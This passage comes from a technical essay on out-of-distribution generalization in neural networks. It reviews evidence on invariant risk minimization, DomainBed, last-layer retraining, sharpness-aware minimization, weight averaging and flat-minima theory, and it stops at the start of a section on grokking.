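| Method | Output when colour agrees | Output when colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
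| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simplified IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplified version depends on colour even more than ERM does, but it incurs no penalty. The gradient at w = 1 is the average of f² − fY, where f is the output and Y is the label, so the penalty is zero whenever f² and fY have the same average. In the last row, both averages are about 0.698 in the first environment and 0.665 in the second.

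True invariance would require the average label to be the same in both environments whenever the output is 0.29, but it is 0.38 in the first and 0.50 in the second. The penalty doesn't detect this because it uses a single average for each environment, and here underconfidence on some inputs cancels overconfidence on others. All three predictors follow shape if they have to choose between +1 and −1, so they classify equally well. The damage is to their confidence, which affects the loss.

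Kamath and colleagues also found problems with full IRM. If several predictors are invariant, it picks the one with the lowest training loss, which may not be the best in new environments. Invariance is also fragile in practice, since a predictor that is exactly invariant for the whole population usually won't be on a finite sample.

### What the counterexamples refute

Duhem's problem of deciding which assumption to blame is easier here than usual, because these results are theorems about stated models. The two-bit example counts against the approximation, since full IRM gets it right. The linear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues counts against the objective itself when there are few environments. Neither result could count against the causal theory, because both models assume that invariant features exist and that a predictor using them will keep working.

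A different example does challenge a strong form of the causal theory, the claim that one should predict only from causes. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a label that depends on ten observed causes and a hidden factor. A predictor that uses the ten causes is wrong 20% of the time in every domain. One of the label's effects copies the label nine times out of ten in every domain. Predicting from this effect alone gives errors of 3% and 5% in the two training domains and 4% in the new one. A third predictor adds an unstable variable to the causes, and its error rises from a few per cent in training to about 50% in the new domain.

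Arjovsky and colleagues showed that only the direct causes of the label are safe to use for prediction if almost anything else in the system may change. That assumption is very cautious. If some effects of the label are also stable, avoiding them wastes information, but the training data alone can't prove which ones will stay stable. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore ask the researcher to state which mechanisms may change. They then calculate the worst error consistent with the data and those assumptions.

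### DomainBed

DomainBed made it much harder to claim that invariance methods work in practice. Two of IRM's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, built it, so they had little reason to favour the baseline. They compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets:

- Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, which has digits at different angles
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, which mix photographs with drawings and other styles
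- VLCS, which combines several collections of photographs
- Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from different places

Each dataset has several domains, or environments. The researchers held out each domain in turn for testing and trained on the rest. They tried each algorithm with 20 random choices of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or IRM's λ. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

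Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose among the 20 settings in three ways. First, they set aside part of each training domain and picked the network with the highest accuracy on those parts, which assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. Second, they left out one training domain at a time, picked the settings that did best on the omitted domains, and retrained on all the training domains. Third, they picked the network that did best on a sample from the test domain. They don't consider this third method a valid way to benchmark, but they included it to see what a perfect selection rule might achieve.

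| How the settings were chosen | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven datasets: ERM | All seven datasets: IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leaving out one training domain | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

None of the eight specialized methods beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. With settings chosen on the training domains, ERM also beat the best published averages on four of the datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that ERM did better because of a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and they noted that the same changes might improve the other methods. A later benchmark study, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), attributes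 most previously reported gains to inconsistent evaluation.

IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST almost disappears unless someone chooses its settings on the test domain. This is expected, because colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains. A network that relies on colour scores about 85% there, while an invariant one can't exceed 75%. Choosing settings by training-domain accuracy therefore discards the invariant networks that IRM is supposed to produce. IRM's small lead in the bottom row comes entirely from this dataset, since it averaged about 1.8 points below ERM on the other six.

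Choosing settings by their accuracy on the test domain can also make a method look better than another when it isn't. Suppose two methods both average 60% on a test domain over many settings, with a standard deviation of one point for the first and five for the second. The best of 20 random settings is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so the reported accuracy will be roughly 62% for the first method and 69% for the second. A user who has to pick settings without access to the test domain would do equally well on average with either. A method with an extra setting that changes its behaviour drastically, like λ, benefits most from this selection.

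IRM's 70.2% is not luck of this sort, because some settings do stop the network relying on colour, but they are hard to find without knowing the answer. One sensible reply is that an invariance method should come with a selection rule based on invariance. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that choosing networks by an independence condition derived from a causal model worked better than choosing by validation accuracy. Its method matched others on average accuracy and beat them on the worst domain. This supplies the selection rule that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had asked for.

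DomainBed may not be a fair test of the causal theory. In six of its datasets, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to labels. The IRM paper ends with a dialogue in which two students conclude that ERM has a good chance of succeeding when people have labelled the images, because people in different environments tend to label the same image in the same way. So the theory, as the paper states it, didn't clearly predict a gain on most of DomainBed. The absence of a gain there therefore doesn't refute the theory, but the theory also applies to fewer practical failures than the story about cows suggests.

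*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed doesn't specify which pretrained weights a network may start from, so information about a supposedly unseen domain may leak in through them. Averaging the weights of networks later improved on ERM's DomainBed results, but the argument for that method doesn't involve causes.

### Retraining only the last layer

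IRM and many competing methods are based on the premise that ordinary training produces the wrong features, and that the whole network must therefore be trained differently. Researchers tested this premise directly in 2022.

Their main point of comparison was group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, apply to neural networks. It requires someone to sort the training data into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. It then minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average:

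minimize max_g L_g(θ) over θ,

where L_g is the average loss on group g. On its own, this did not work. A large network can fit every training example, and then the loss is close to zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. With early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, began with Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and the smallest group has 56 images. A network trained with ERM scored 73.8% on its worst group. The same network scored 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, compared with 95.5% for a network trained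 on grey backgrounds from the start. Even a network trained only on matching backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%. These networks could recognize the birds, but they gave the background too much weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy therefore changes only the last layer of a network trained with ERM. Their method, deep feature reweighting, discards that layer, keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits a new last layer, a logistic regression, to a small dataset with equal numbers from each group. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and the spurious feature is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, and the spurious feature is words such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to judge whether a comment is toxic,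 and the spurious feature is mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| ERM with a retrained last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Retraining one layer did about as well as group DRO on three of the datasets and three points worse on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, it also lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on data with the same group proportions as the training set, as one would expect if it removed a spurious correlation.

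The retraining improved worst-group accuracy without changing the features, but group DRO might still work by improving them. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, checked this by retraining the last layer of networks trained with ERM and with group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO before the retraining, and 91.1% and 90.0% after it. Across six image and text datasets, none of the group methods they tried kept an advantage over ERM of more than one or two points. If group DRO had learned better features, its advantage should have survived the retraining, so its gain seems to come almost entirely from how the last layer weights the features.

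This is a strong result against the premise, but it has limits:

- Most of these networks had already learned from ImageNet or large collections of text, which may have supplied the useful features. Izmailov and colleagues found that the type of pretraining mattered a great deal. Kirichenko and colleagues did get similar results without pretraining, on images made by stacking a simple picture on top of a harder one. Retraining worked less well when the simple half predicted the label perfectly and the other half was much harder to recognize.
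- The last layer isn't always enough. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. Fitting the new classifier to features from all the layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.
- Retraining requires balanced data, so someone must already know what the spurious feature is. IRM only needs to know which environment each example came from.
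- Izmailov and colleagues tested group DRO and simpler reweighting methods, not IRM. Their result makes it doubtful that IRM's gains come from better features, but it doesn't show it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also applied their method to the texture study by Geirhos and colleagues, where the features did seem to matter. Fitting a new last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 to the repainted ImageNet photographs raised its shape bias from 21% to 34% but lowered its accuracy on corrupted images from 39.8% to 36.7%. A network trained in full on both repainted and original photographs had almost the same shape bias, 35%, but scored 45.7% on the corrupted images. A third network, which had some further training on the originals, had slightly less shape bias than the ordinary one but still scored 42.3%. So repainting probably improves the features in some way that shape bias doesn't measure.

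### Invariance methods since 2022

Supporters of IRM replied that earlier comparisons had trained it badly. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noticed that nearly everyone had copied the original set-up for Colored MNIST, which used all 50,000 training images at every step. They trained seven versions of IRM on batches of 1,000. Average accuracy across a range of test environments rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and the differences between the versions shrank considerably. One version that was almost two points behind IRMv1 with the full batch matched it with small batches. This helps IRM a little, but it undermines the theories behind the newer versions, because part of their apparent advantage came from the batch size. Zhang and colleagues also showed that testing in a single environment, as the original study did, can make a predictor look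 more invariant than it is.

On natural data, the results are still modest. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for shifts between data sources, cites a 2021 study of language inference by Dranker and colleagues in which IRM improved little on ERM. How much IRM helps depends on the sample size and on how common and strong the spurious correlation is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that such methods can fail when there are too few environments, the environments don't vary the right thing, the features become invariant but useless, or the optimization goes badly.

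The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), which used three text datasets and created spurious correlations in three ways: the label produced the misleading feature, a hidden factor influenced both, or the selection of examples linked them. When the correlation reversed, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points. IRM still helped in further tests with more natural correlations, such as that between gender and profession in short biographies, but the penalty needed careful tuning when the features carried real meaning.

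The main experiments have the same weakness as Colored MNIST, because the researchers made each correlation vary between two environments and then reversed it in the test. The experiments do show that IRM can cope with several causal structures, which Colored MNIST couldn't show.

They also fit surprisingly well with the work on last layers. Grunenwald and colleagues froze a pretrained language model and trained only a single linear layer on top of it, so IRM could not have improved the features. It succeeded by weighting existing features differently, as retraining the last layer does, but it used differences between environments instead of balanced data. IRM was originally meant to learn a better representation, but it may be more useful for choosing among features that ordinary training has already learned.

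In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) still defends the broader principle, arguing that we should judge a statement's truth by whether it stays the same across relevant changes of environment, not by its probability under one body of data. The argument is philosophical and draws on Robert Nozick, who held that objective facts are those that remain invariant under such changes. Lopez-Paz also repeats Nozick's warning that Newton's theory, though false, predicts well wherever it agrees with relativity. Invariance methods face the same difficulty, because a predictor can be correct in every environment researchers have collected and still fail in the next one.

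## Flat minima, sharpness-aware minimization and weight averaging

Invariance methods rarely beat ERM on DomainBed, but a method that came from a theory about the shape of the loss landscape beat it by a clear margin. The theory is that a network does well on new data if training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the training loss. The theory also led to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a change to gradient descent that lowers ordinary test error. Both methods work, but the theory itself has done much worse when tested directly.

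### Sharp and flat minima

A large network can usually fit its training data perfectly in many different ways, some of which work much better on new data than others. Researchers have suspected since the 1990s that the better solutions lie at flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. The usual argument is that test data differ a little from training data, so the loss landscape shifts slightly, which barely changes the loss at a flat minimum but can change it a lot at a sharp one. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, describe another argument. The weights at a flat minimum can be rounded coarsely without harming the network, so the network has a short description, and networks with short descriptions should generalize better.

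Early evidence came from a 2016 study by Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues, which found that networks trained on large batches ended up in sharper minima and did worse on new data than networks trained on small batches.

The standard definition of the sharpness of a training loss L at weights w is

s(w) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

This is the most the loss can rise when the weights move a distance of at most ρ. At the bottom of a simple bowl with curvature a, it equals aρ²/2.

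By this definition, networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and its loss is ½(uv − 1)². Any weights with uv = 1 are a minimum, and they all give the same function. But the largest curvature at such a minimum is u² + v², which is 2 when u = v = 1 and about 100 when u = 10 and v = 0.1. The second network is therefore about fifty times as sharp as the first. Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that the weights of ReLU networks can be rescaled in a similar way, so a network that generalizes well can be arbitrarily sharp.

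Jungmin Kwon and colleagues later proposed adaptive sharpness, which avoids this problem by limiting the change to each weight in proportion to the weight's size. This measure gives the same value for both versions of the tiny network. Defenders of the theory can also reply that ordinary training doesn't produce such lopsided weights. Dinh's argument therefore refutes the claim that every sharp minimum is bad, but not the claim that flatness explains the success of networks trained in practice.

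### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the theory into a training method. They began with a generalization bound. With high probability over the choice of training set,

L_new(w) ≤ max L(w + ε) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²), where the maximum is over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

L_new is the expected loss on new examples from the same distribution, and h is an increasing function. The first term on the right is the training loss plus the sharpness. The exact form of h depends on details of the proof, so the researchers replaced it with a standard penalty on large weights. SAM's objective is then

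minimize [ max L(w + ε) ] + λ‖w‖² over w.

Finding the worst ε exactly at every step would take far too long. But close to w, the loss is roughly L(w) + ε·∇L(w), which rises fastest in the direction of the gradient. The worst change of length ρ is therefore about

ε̂ = ρ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖.

Each update now has two steps. SAM first climbs from w to w + ε̂ and computes the gradient there. It then goes back to w and uses that gradient to descend:

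w ← w − η∇L(w + ε̂).

SAM takes two gradient computations per update instead of one, so Foret and colleagues also trained the ordinary networks for twice as long and reported the better of their two results. SAM still had lower error in every comparison on the in-distribution test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With a WideResNet, a standard image classifier, it lowered the error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100.

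The derivation is unusually explicit, but it takes one shortcut. Because ε̂ depends on w, the exact gradient of the objective contains further terms, which the researchers dropped to save time. When they restored these terms in an initial experiment, the results got worse. That is a little odd if SAM works for the stated reason, since the fuller version follows the theory more closely.

### Random changes, worst-case changes and small batches

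Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examined the link between the bound and the method by training ResNets on both CIFAR datasets with ordinary training and with three ways of disturbing the weights. The first used random changes, the second used the worst change for the whole training set, as in the objective above, and the third used a separate worst change for each batch of 128 examples, as SAM does in practice. Only the batch version clearly lowered the test error. Random changes helped only marginally, and the worst change for the whole training set didn't help substantially.

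The proof of the bound is about random changes. The worst change raises the loss at least as much as a typical random one, so the bound remains true with the worst change in place of a random one, but it becomes looser. Choosing a separate worst change for each batch makes it looser still, because

Σ_batches max_ε L_batch(w + ε) ≥ max_ε Σ_batches L_batch(w + ε).

Only the batch version clearly helped, although it should have been the worst of the three if the bound predicted test error. As with Adam, the theorem published with the method seems to have little to do with why the method works.

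Flatness could still be the reason if the bound expressed it poorly. Small batches might let SAM find the worst change more accurately. Its single uphill step can fall far short of it, and in one case a search with 100 steps found a rise in the loss about ten times as large. But training with ten uphill steps instead of one did not noticeably improve the test error. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that SAM instead changes which of the many perfect fits gradient descent reaches, and they prove this for one very simple kind of network.

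They also measured the sharpness of networks that had reached zero training error. At the same batch size, the SAM network was flatter and more accurate than the ERM network, as the theory predicts. But a SAM network trained on batches of 1,024 had a higher test error than an ERM network trained on batches of 128 (6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10, and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100), even though it was flatter. Batch size therefore affects test error in some way that sharpness doesn't capture, which is awkward for a theory that became popular because it seemed to explain the effect of batch size. The comparison doesn't show that flattening a network does harm, because the two networks differ in both method and batch size.

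### SWAD

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, applied the theory to out-of-distribution data. They proved that a network's loss in a new domain is at most

max L(θ + δ) + ½ · (average divergence between the training domains and the new one) + C,

where the maximum is over changes δ of length at most γ, and C depends on γ and on the number of examples. The proof assumes that the correct label for a given input is the same in every domain.

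They used a form of weight averaging instead of SAM. Ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of a flat region, and averaging the weights from several points in the same run gives a solution closer to the region's centre. An earlier method, stochastic weight averaging, saved the weights every few epochs and averaged fewer than ten sets. Their method, stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD), saves the weights after every training step and uses the validation loss to decide when to start and stop averaging.

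The table gives average accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets of real images, without the two digit datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy in new domains |
| --- | --- |
| ERM, published result | 63.3% |
| ERM, trained by Cha and colleagues | 64.2% |
| CORAL, the best earlier method | 64.5% |
| SAM | 64.5% |
| SAM with SWAD | 65.5% |
| SWAD | 66.9% |
| CORAL with SWAD | 67.3% |

The paper's headline gain over ERM is 3.6 points, but 2.7 is a fairer figure because Cha and colleagues trained three times as long as usual on DomainNet, the largest dataset. The longer training alone raised ERM's accuracy there from 40.9% to 44.0%. A gain of 2.7 points is still large on a benchmark where most methods had gained nothing.

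Their controls were better than most. To test whether SWAD simply improves the network in general, they compared it on PACS with several methods known to raise in-distribution accuracy. One was CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another. It raised in-distribution accuracy from 96.6% to 97.6%, almost as much as SWAD (97.7%). But CutMix lowered accuracy in new domains from 85.3% to 83.8%, while SWAD raised it to 87.1%. So raising in-distribution accuracy was not enough to produce the gain in new domains.

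Cha and colleagues also measured flatness, the proposed mediator. They moved the weights a fixed distance in 100 random directions and recorded the average rise in the loss, both in the training domains and in the new one, then repeated this for several distances. SWAD's solutions were flatter than those of ERM, SAM and the older averaging method in every comparison.

These controls leave open whether averaging helps for some reason other than flatness. The closest thing to a test was a moving average of the weights, which gained only 0.2 points on PACS, well within the noise. But a moving average gives most weight to the latest steps, over which the network barely changes, so it is a fairly weak form of averaging.

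### Averaging as an ensemble

Ramé and colleagues proposed that weight averaging works because it approximates ensembling, which averages the predictions of several networks. They raised three objections to the flatness explanation.

The first was about the bound, which adds the flatness term to the divergence term. Extra flatness therefore lowers the bound by the same amount however much the new domain differs from the training data, so the theory gives no reason to expect averaging to be especially useful out of distribution.

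The second was about SAM, which also finds flat minima but scored only 64.5%, barely more than the ERM networks Cha and colleagues trained themselves. Ramé and colleagues measured the curvature of networks trained on Office-Home and found SAM about as flat as a single-run average, but the average was more accurate in the new domain. Their result weakens the possible defence that SWAD's solutions were flatter than SAM's.

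Their last and most damaging complaint was that combining SAM with averaging gave flatter solutions than either method alone but was no more accurate than averaging by itself. If flatness explains the gain in accuracy, the flatter solutions should have been more accurate. Cha and colleagues had also found that adding SAM to SWAD lowered average accuracy from 66.9% to 65.5%. They guessed that SAM makes the networks along a training run too similar to each other. If that is right, variety among the networks matters as well as flatness.

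Ramé and colleagues built their theory on that variety. They first showed that if M networks have similar weights, averaging the weights gives nearly the same predictions as averaging the networks' outputs. They then split the expected squared error of the averaged network into four parts:

error = bias² + (1/M)·variance + ((M − 1)/M)·covariance + O(Δ²).

- Bias is the gap between the correct answer and the average prediction over all possible training runs.
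- Variance is how much a single run's prediction differs from that average.
- Covariance is how far two runs tend to differ from it in the same direction.
- The last term, locality, grows with the distance Δ between the networks' weights and their average. If it is large, averaging the weights no longer resembles averaging the outputs.

Suppose the variance is 1, the covariance is 0.6 and M is 20. The two middle terms add up to 0.05 + 0.57 = 0.62, compared with 1 for a single network. If the runs are more diverse and the covariance falls to 0.3, the sum falls to about 0.34, but averaging does not reduce the bias.

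If networks label the training distribution almost perfectly on average, correlation shift, a change in how inputs relate to labels, adds to the bias. For extremely wide networks whose training examples have little in common, Ramé and colleagues derived that the variance grows with diversity shift, as test inputs move away from the training inputs. Averaging should therefore help under diversity shift but not under correlation shift. However, test inputs unlike anything in training also add to the bias, and the researchers rely on pretraining to keep that part small.

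### Two predictions of the ensemble theory

If variety is what matters, averaging networks from separate training runs should beat averaging along one run. Ramé and colleagues called this diverse weight averaging. All the runs start from the same pretrained network but use different settings, such as learning rate and dropout. The table gives average accuracy on the same five datasets. For the right-hand column, the researchers trained the last layer alone before training the rest.

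| Method | Last layer starts random | Last layer trained first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Weights averaged along one run | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Weights averaged over 20 runs | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Weights averaged over 60 runs | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Predictions averaged over 20 runs | 67.1% | 67.2% |

The best result, 68.0%, is 1.1 points above SWAD, but part of that gain comes from training the last layer first, which helped every method. Within a column, separate runs beat a single run, as predicted, but only by 0.2 to 0.5 points with 20 runs and by 0.5 to 0.9 with 60. The 60 runs also used three different splits of the data, so together they learned from more examples.

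More detailed measurements fit the theory better. On Office-Home, averaging helped more when the networks made different mistakes, and the advantage of separate runs grew as the researchers averaged more of them. They also tested the guess about SAM and found that networks along a SAM run made more similar mistakes than networks along an ordinary run. The theory was designed with the poor result of SAM and SWAD in mind, so it accommodates that result but did not predict it. Measuring the similarity of the mistakes was a further test that the theory could have failed.

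The bottom row of the table may be the best evidence against the flatness explanation. Averaging predictions does not change the sharpness of any network, yet it still produced most or all of the gain. An improvement of this size therefore does not require flatness. Flatness might still contribute to weight averaging, since two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways, but little of the gain needs flatness to explain it.

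The other prediction was that averaging would fail under correlation shift. It did fail on Colored MNIST, but the prediction was easy to confirm there. When the researchers chose settings on the training domains, every method, including IRM, scored about 10% on the digits with reversed colours, so averaging did no worse than the other methods. When they chose settings on the test domain, ERM scored 21.5% on those digits, while both kinds of averaging scored about 10%. But ERM had an advantage, because the researchers could pick its single best network, whereas averaging mixes good networks with bad ones.

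The failure wasn't comparatively novel either. The theorem behind SWAD assumes that labels don't change between domains, so the flatness theory made no prediction about Colored MNIST. The case for the ensemble theory rests much more on the results with SAM and with averaged predictions.

### Sharpness across many networks

A broader way to test the flatness theory is to train many networks and check whether the flatter ones generalize better. Yiding Jiang and colleagues did this and reported a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization. In 2020, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected that summarizing results across many networks can hide failures. They argued that researchers should judge a measure by its robustness, meaning how well it predicts generalization in the settings where it does worst.

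Suppose a measure of flatness correctly predicts which of two networks generalizes better 90% of the time when they differ in learning rate, 90% when they differ in batch size, and 20% when they differ in data augmentation, for an average of 67%. If flatness were the cause of good generalization, the measure should predict correctly whatever made one network flatter than the other. The 20% is therefore more important than the average for testing the theory.

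Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, extended the comparison to larger networks. They used adaptive sharpness, so the objection about rescaling didn't apply. They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, and a weak one, that the flattest networks all do well, even if some sharp ones do too.

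They found neither pattern. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from about 22% to 37%, the correlation was close to zero or negative. They also looked at 50 copies of BERT, a language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed and were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. On one kind of unfamiliar sentence, accuracy in the full set of copies ranged from 5% to 55%, but sharpness barely predicted which copies would do well, and its correlation with the error never exceeded 0.04.

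The most surprising result came from 72 versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on a very large collection of images and captions. All but the original were trained further on ImageNet. The sharper versions consistently had lower error on sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs. The learning rate probably explains this. Higher rates led to flatter solutions, but they also changed more of the features CLIP had learned from its much larger dataset, and those features helped on unfamiliar images.

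The learning rate affects both sharpness and accuracy, so this correlation doesn't show that making a network flatter harms it. Flattening CLIP while keeping its features intact might well raise accuracy. But people who use sharpness to predict which network will cope with a distribution shift will sometimes choose the worst one.

### Flat minima that memorize

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied a task simple enough for exact proofs. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The researchers proved what the flattest solutions look like for four small networks, each with one hidden layer, and then trained the networks with SAM.

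| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM's solution generalize? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No constants added in the hidden layer | Yes | Yes |
| Constants added | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

The proof for the third network also needs an unusually complete training set, though SAM did well without one.

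The second network can memorize the training set because each hidden unit can add a constant to its input that makes it respond to only one training example. The network then gives the right answer on every training example and zero for all other inputs. Wen and colleagues proved that no perfect fit is flatter than this one. In their experiments, d was 30 and the training set had 100 examples. There are more than a billion possible inputs of that length, so the memorizing network would be wrong on nearly all of them. SAM found a flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, but that solution did worse on new inputs.

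The last row matters more for what a success can confirm. Here too, some of the flattest solutions memorize and others generalize perfectly, so flatness gives no reason to prefer either kind. SAM still found one that generalized. Something else about SAM must have made the difference, but anyone who saw only the accuracy would have counted this as a success for the flatness theory.

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, proved similar results for convex problems, where all minima of the training loss are equally low and lie in a single valley. They constructed a problem in which a flat minimum does badly on new data while a sharp one generalizes as well as possible. This holds even under their very strict definition of flatness, which requires the loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum.

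They then analysed two algorithms. The first finds the exact worst change within a radius r at every step. It quickly reaches a flat minimum, but that minimum can still generalize badly if r is larger than ρ, and the longer the training, the less r has to exceed ρ for this to happen. The second is SAM with its usual shortcut, which may not reach a flat minimum and can also generalize badly. Ordinary gradient descent, with a suitable step size, generalizes optimally on the same class of problems. The failures occur in specially constructed worst cases, so they are weak evidence of how often SAM fails on photographs, but they rule out any general theorem that flatness is enough for good generalization.

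Fan and colleagues looked for sharp minima that generalize. They trained some networks on a small part of a dataset and others on much more of it, then compared them on the loss landscape of the small part. To measure flatness, they estimated the volume of the region around each solution where the training loss stayed low. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on more data did much better on new examples, even though the low-loss regions around them were far smaller.

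When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled examples to the training set, the resulting networks also sat in sharp minima with small volumes, but they generalized poorly. The sharp minima in the small dataset's landscape therefore include both the best solutions and the worst. Training tends to find large, flat regions, which are much better than the worst solutions, and this may be why flatness seemed to explain good generalization. Extra data shrink the large regions faster than the good small ones, so the good ones become easier to find.

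This doesn't count against using SAM on a small dataset. Fan and colleagues found the good sharp solutions only because they had more data, and nobody knows how to identify them from the small dataset alone.

### What survives of the theory

Flatness correlates with better generalization in some settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and kept those with nearly perfect training accuracy. Among networks trained with the same data augmentation, the flatter ones generalized clearly better. The pattern disappeared when the researchers pooled networks trained with different augmentation, and vision transformers trained on the same data didn't show it reliably even when they shared the same augmentation. Fan and colleagues found that larger volumes correlated with higher test accuracy when only the batch size varied, which fits the observation from 2016.

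Wen and colleagues prove that flatness is sufficient for generalization in one case. For their network without added constants, every flattest solution generalizes once the number of training examples is a little more than proportional to d. Flatness helps there because it limits the size of the weights, and a network whose weights are limited in this way cannot memorize. Adding a constant to each hidden unit removes the guarantee, so a theory of flatness would have to specify the architectures it applies to.

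It would also have to specify which kind of sharpness matters. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared two kinds in a simple linear model with weights β. With a suitable scaling, the average rise in the loss under random changes depends on the sum of the absolute values of β, which is small when only a few inputs matter. The worst-case rise depends only on the largest absolute value, which is small when the weights are spread evenly. The average rise is therefore the better measure for data where a few inputs determine the answer, and the worst-case rise is better where many inputs contribute equally. In one set of experiments with the model, the two measures gave opposite results.

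This leaves defenders of the theory a lot of freedom. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared twelve versions of sharpness, each at several radii, and one of so many is likely to match almost any set of results. A match would be good evidence only if someone had derived the right version from the data and architecture before measuring the test error. That is possible for the linear model, but nobody has done it for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

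## Grokking and the prediction of unseen phenomena

The researchers who proposed one theory of grokking used it to predict new effects before looking for them. In grokking, a small network fits its training data early and generalizes much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported this in networks that learned simple mathematical operations from examples.

The usual example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 = 7. There are 12,769 (113²) possible questions. Researchers train a network on a random subset of them and test it on the rest. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a run in which the network answered every training question correctly by step 200 but did not generalize well until about step 6,000.

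This test is in-distribution, so grokking is relevant to why networks generalize at all but provides little evidence about how they perform when the data shifts.

For each possible answer, the network outputs a score called a logit. A function called the softmax turns these scores z into probabilities:

q_k = e^{z_k} / Σⱼ e^{z_j}.

The loss is −log q, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. In exact arithmetic the loss never reaches zero, so training continues to change the network after the network has answered every training question correctly. Scaling up all the logits then lowers the loss, because it makes the network more confident without changing any answer. Most of these experiments also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

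### The weight-norm account

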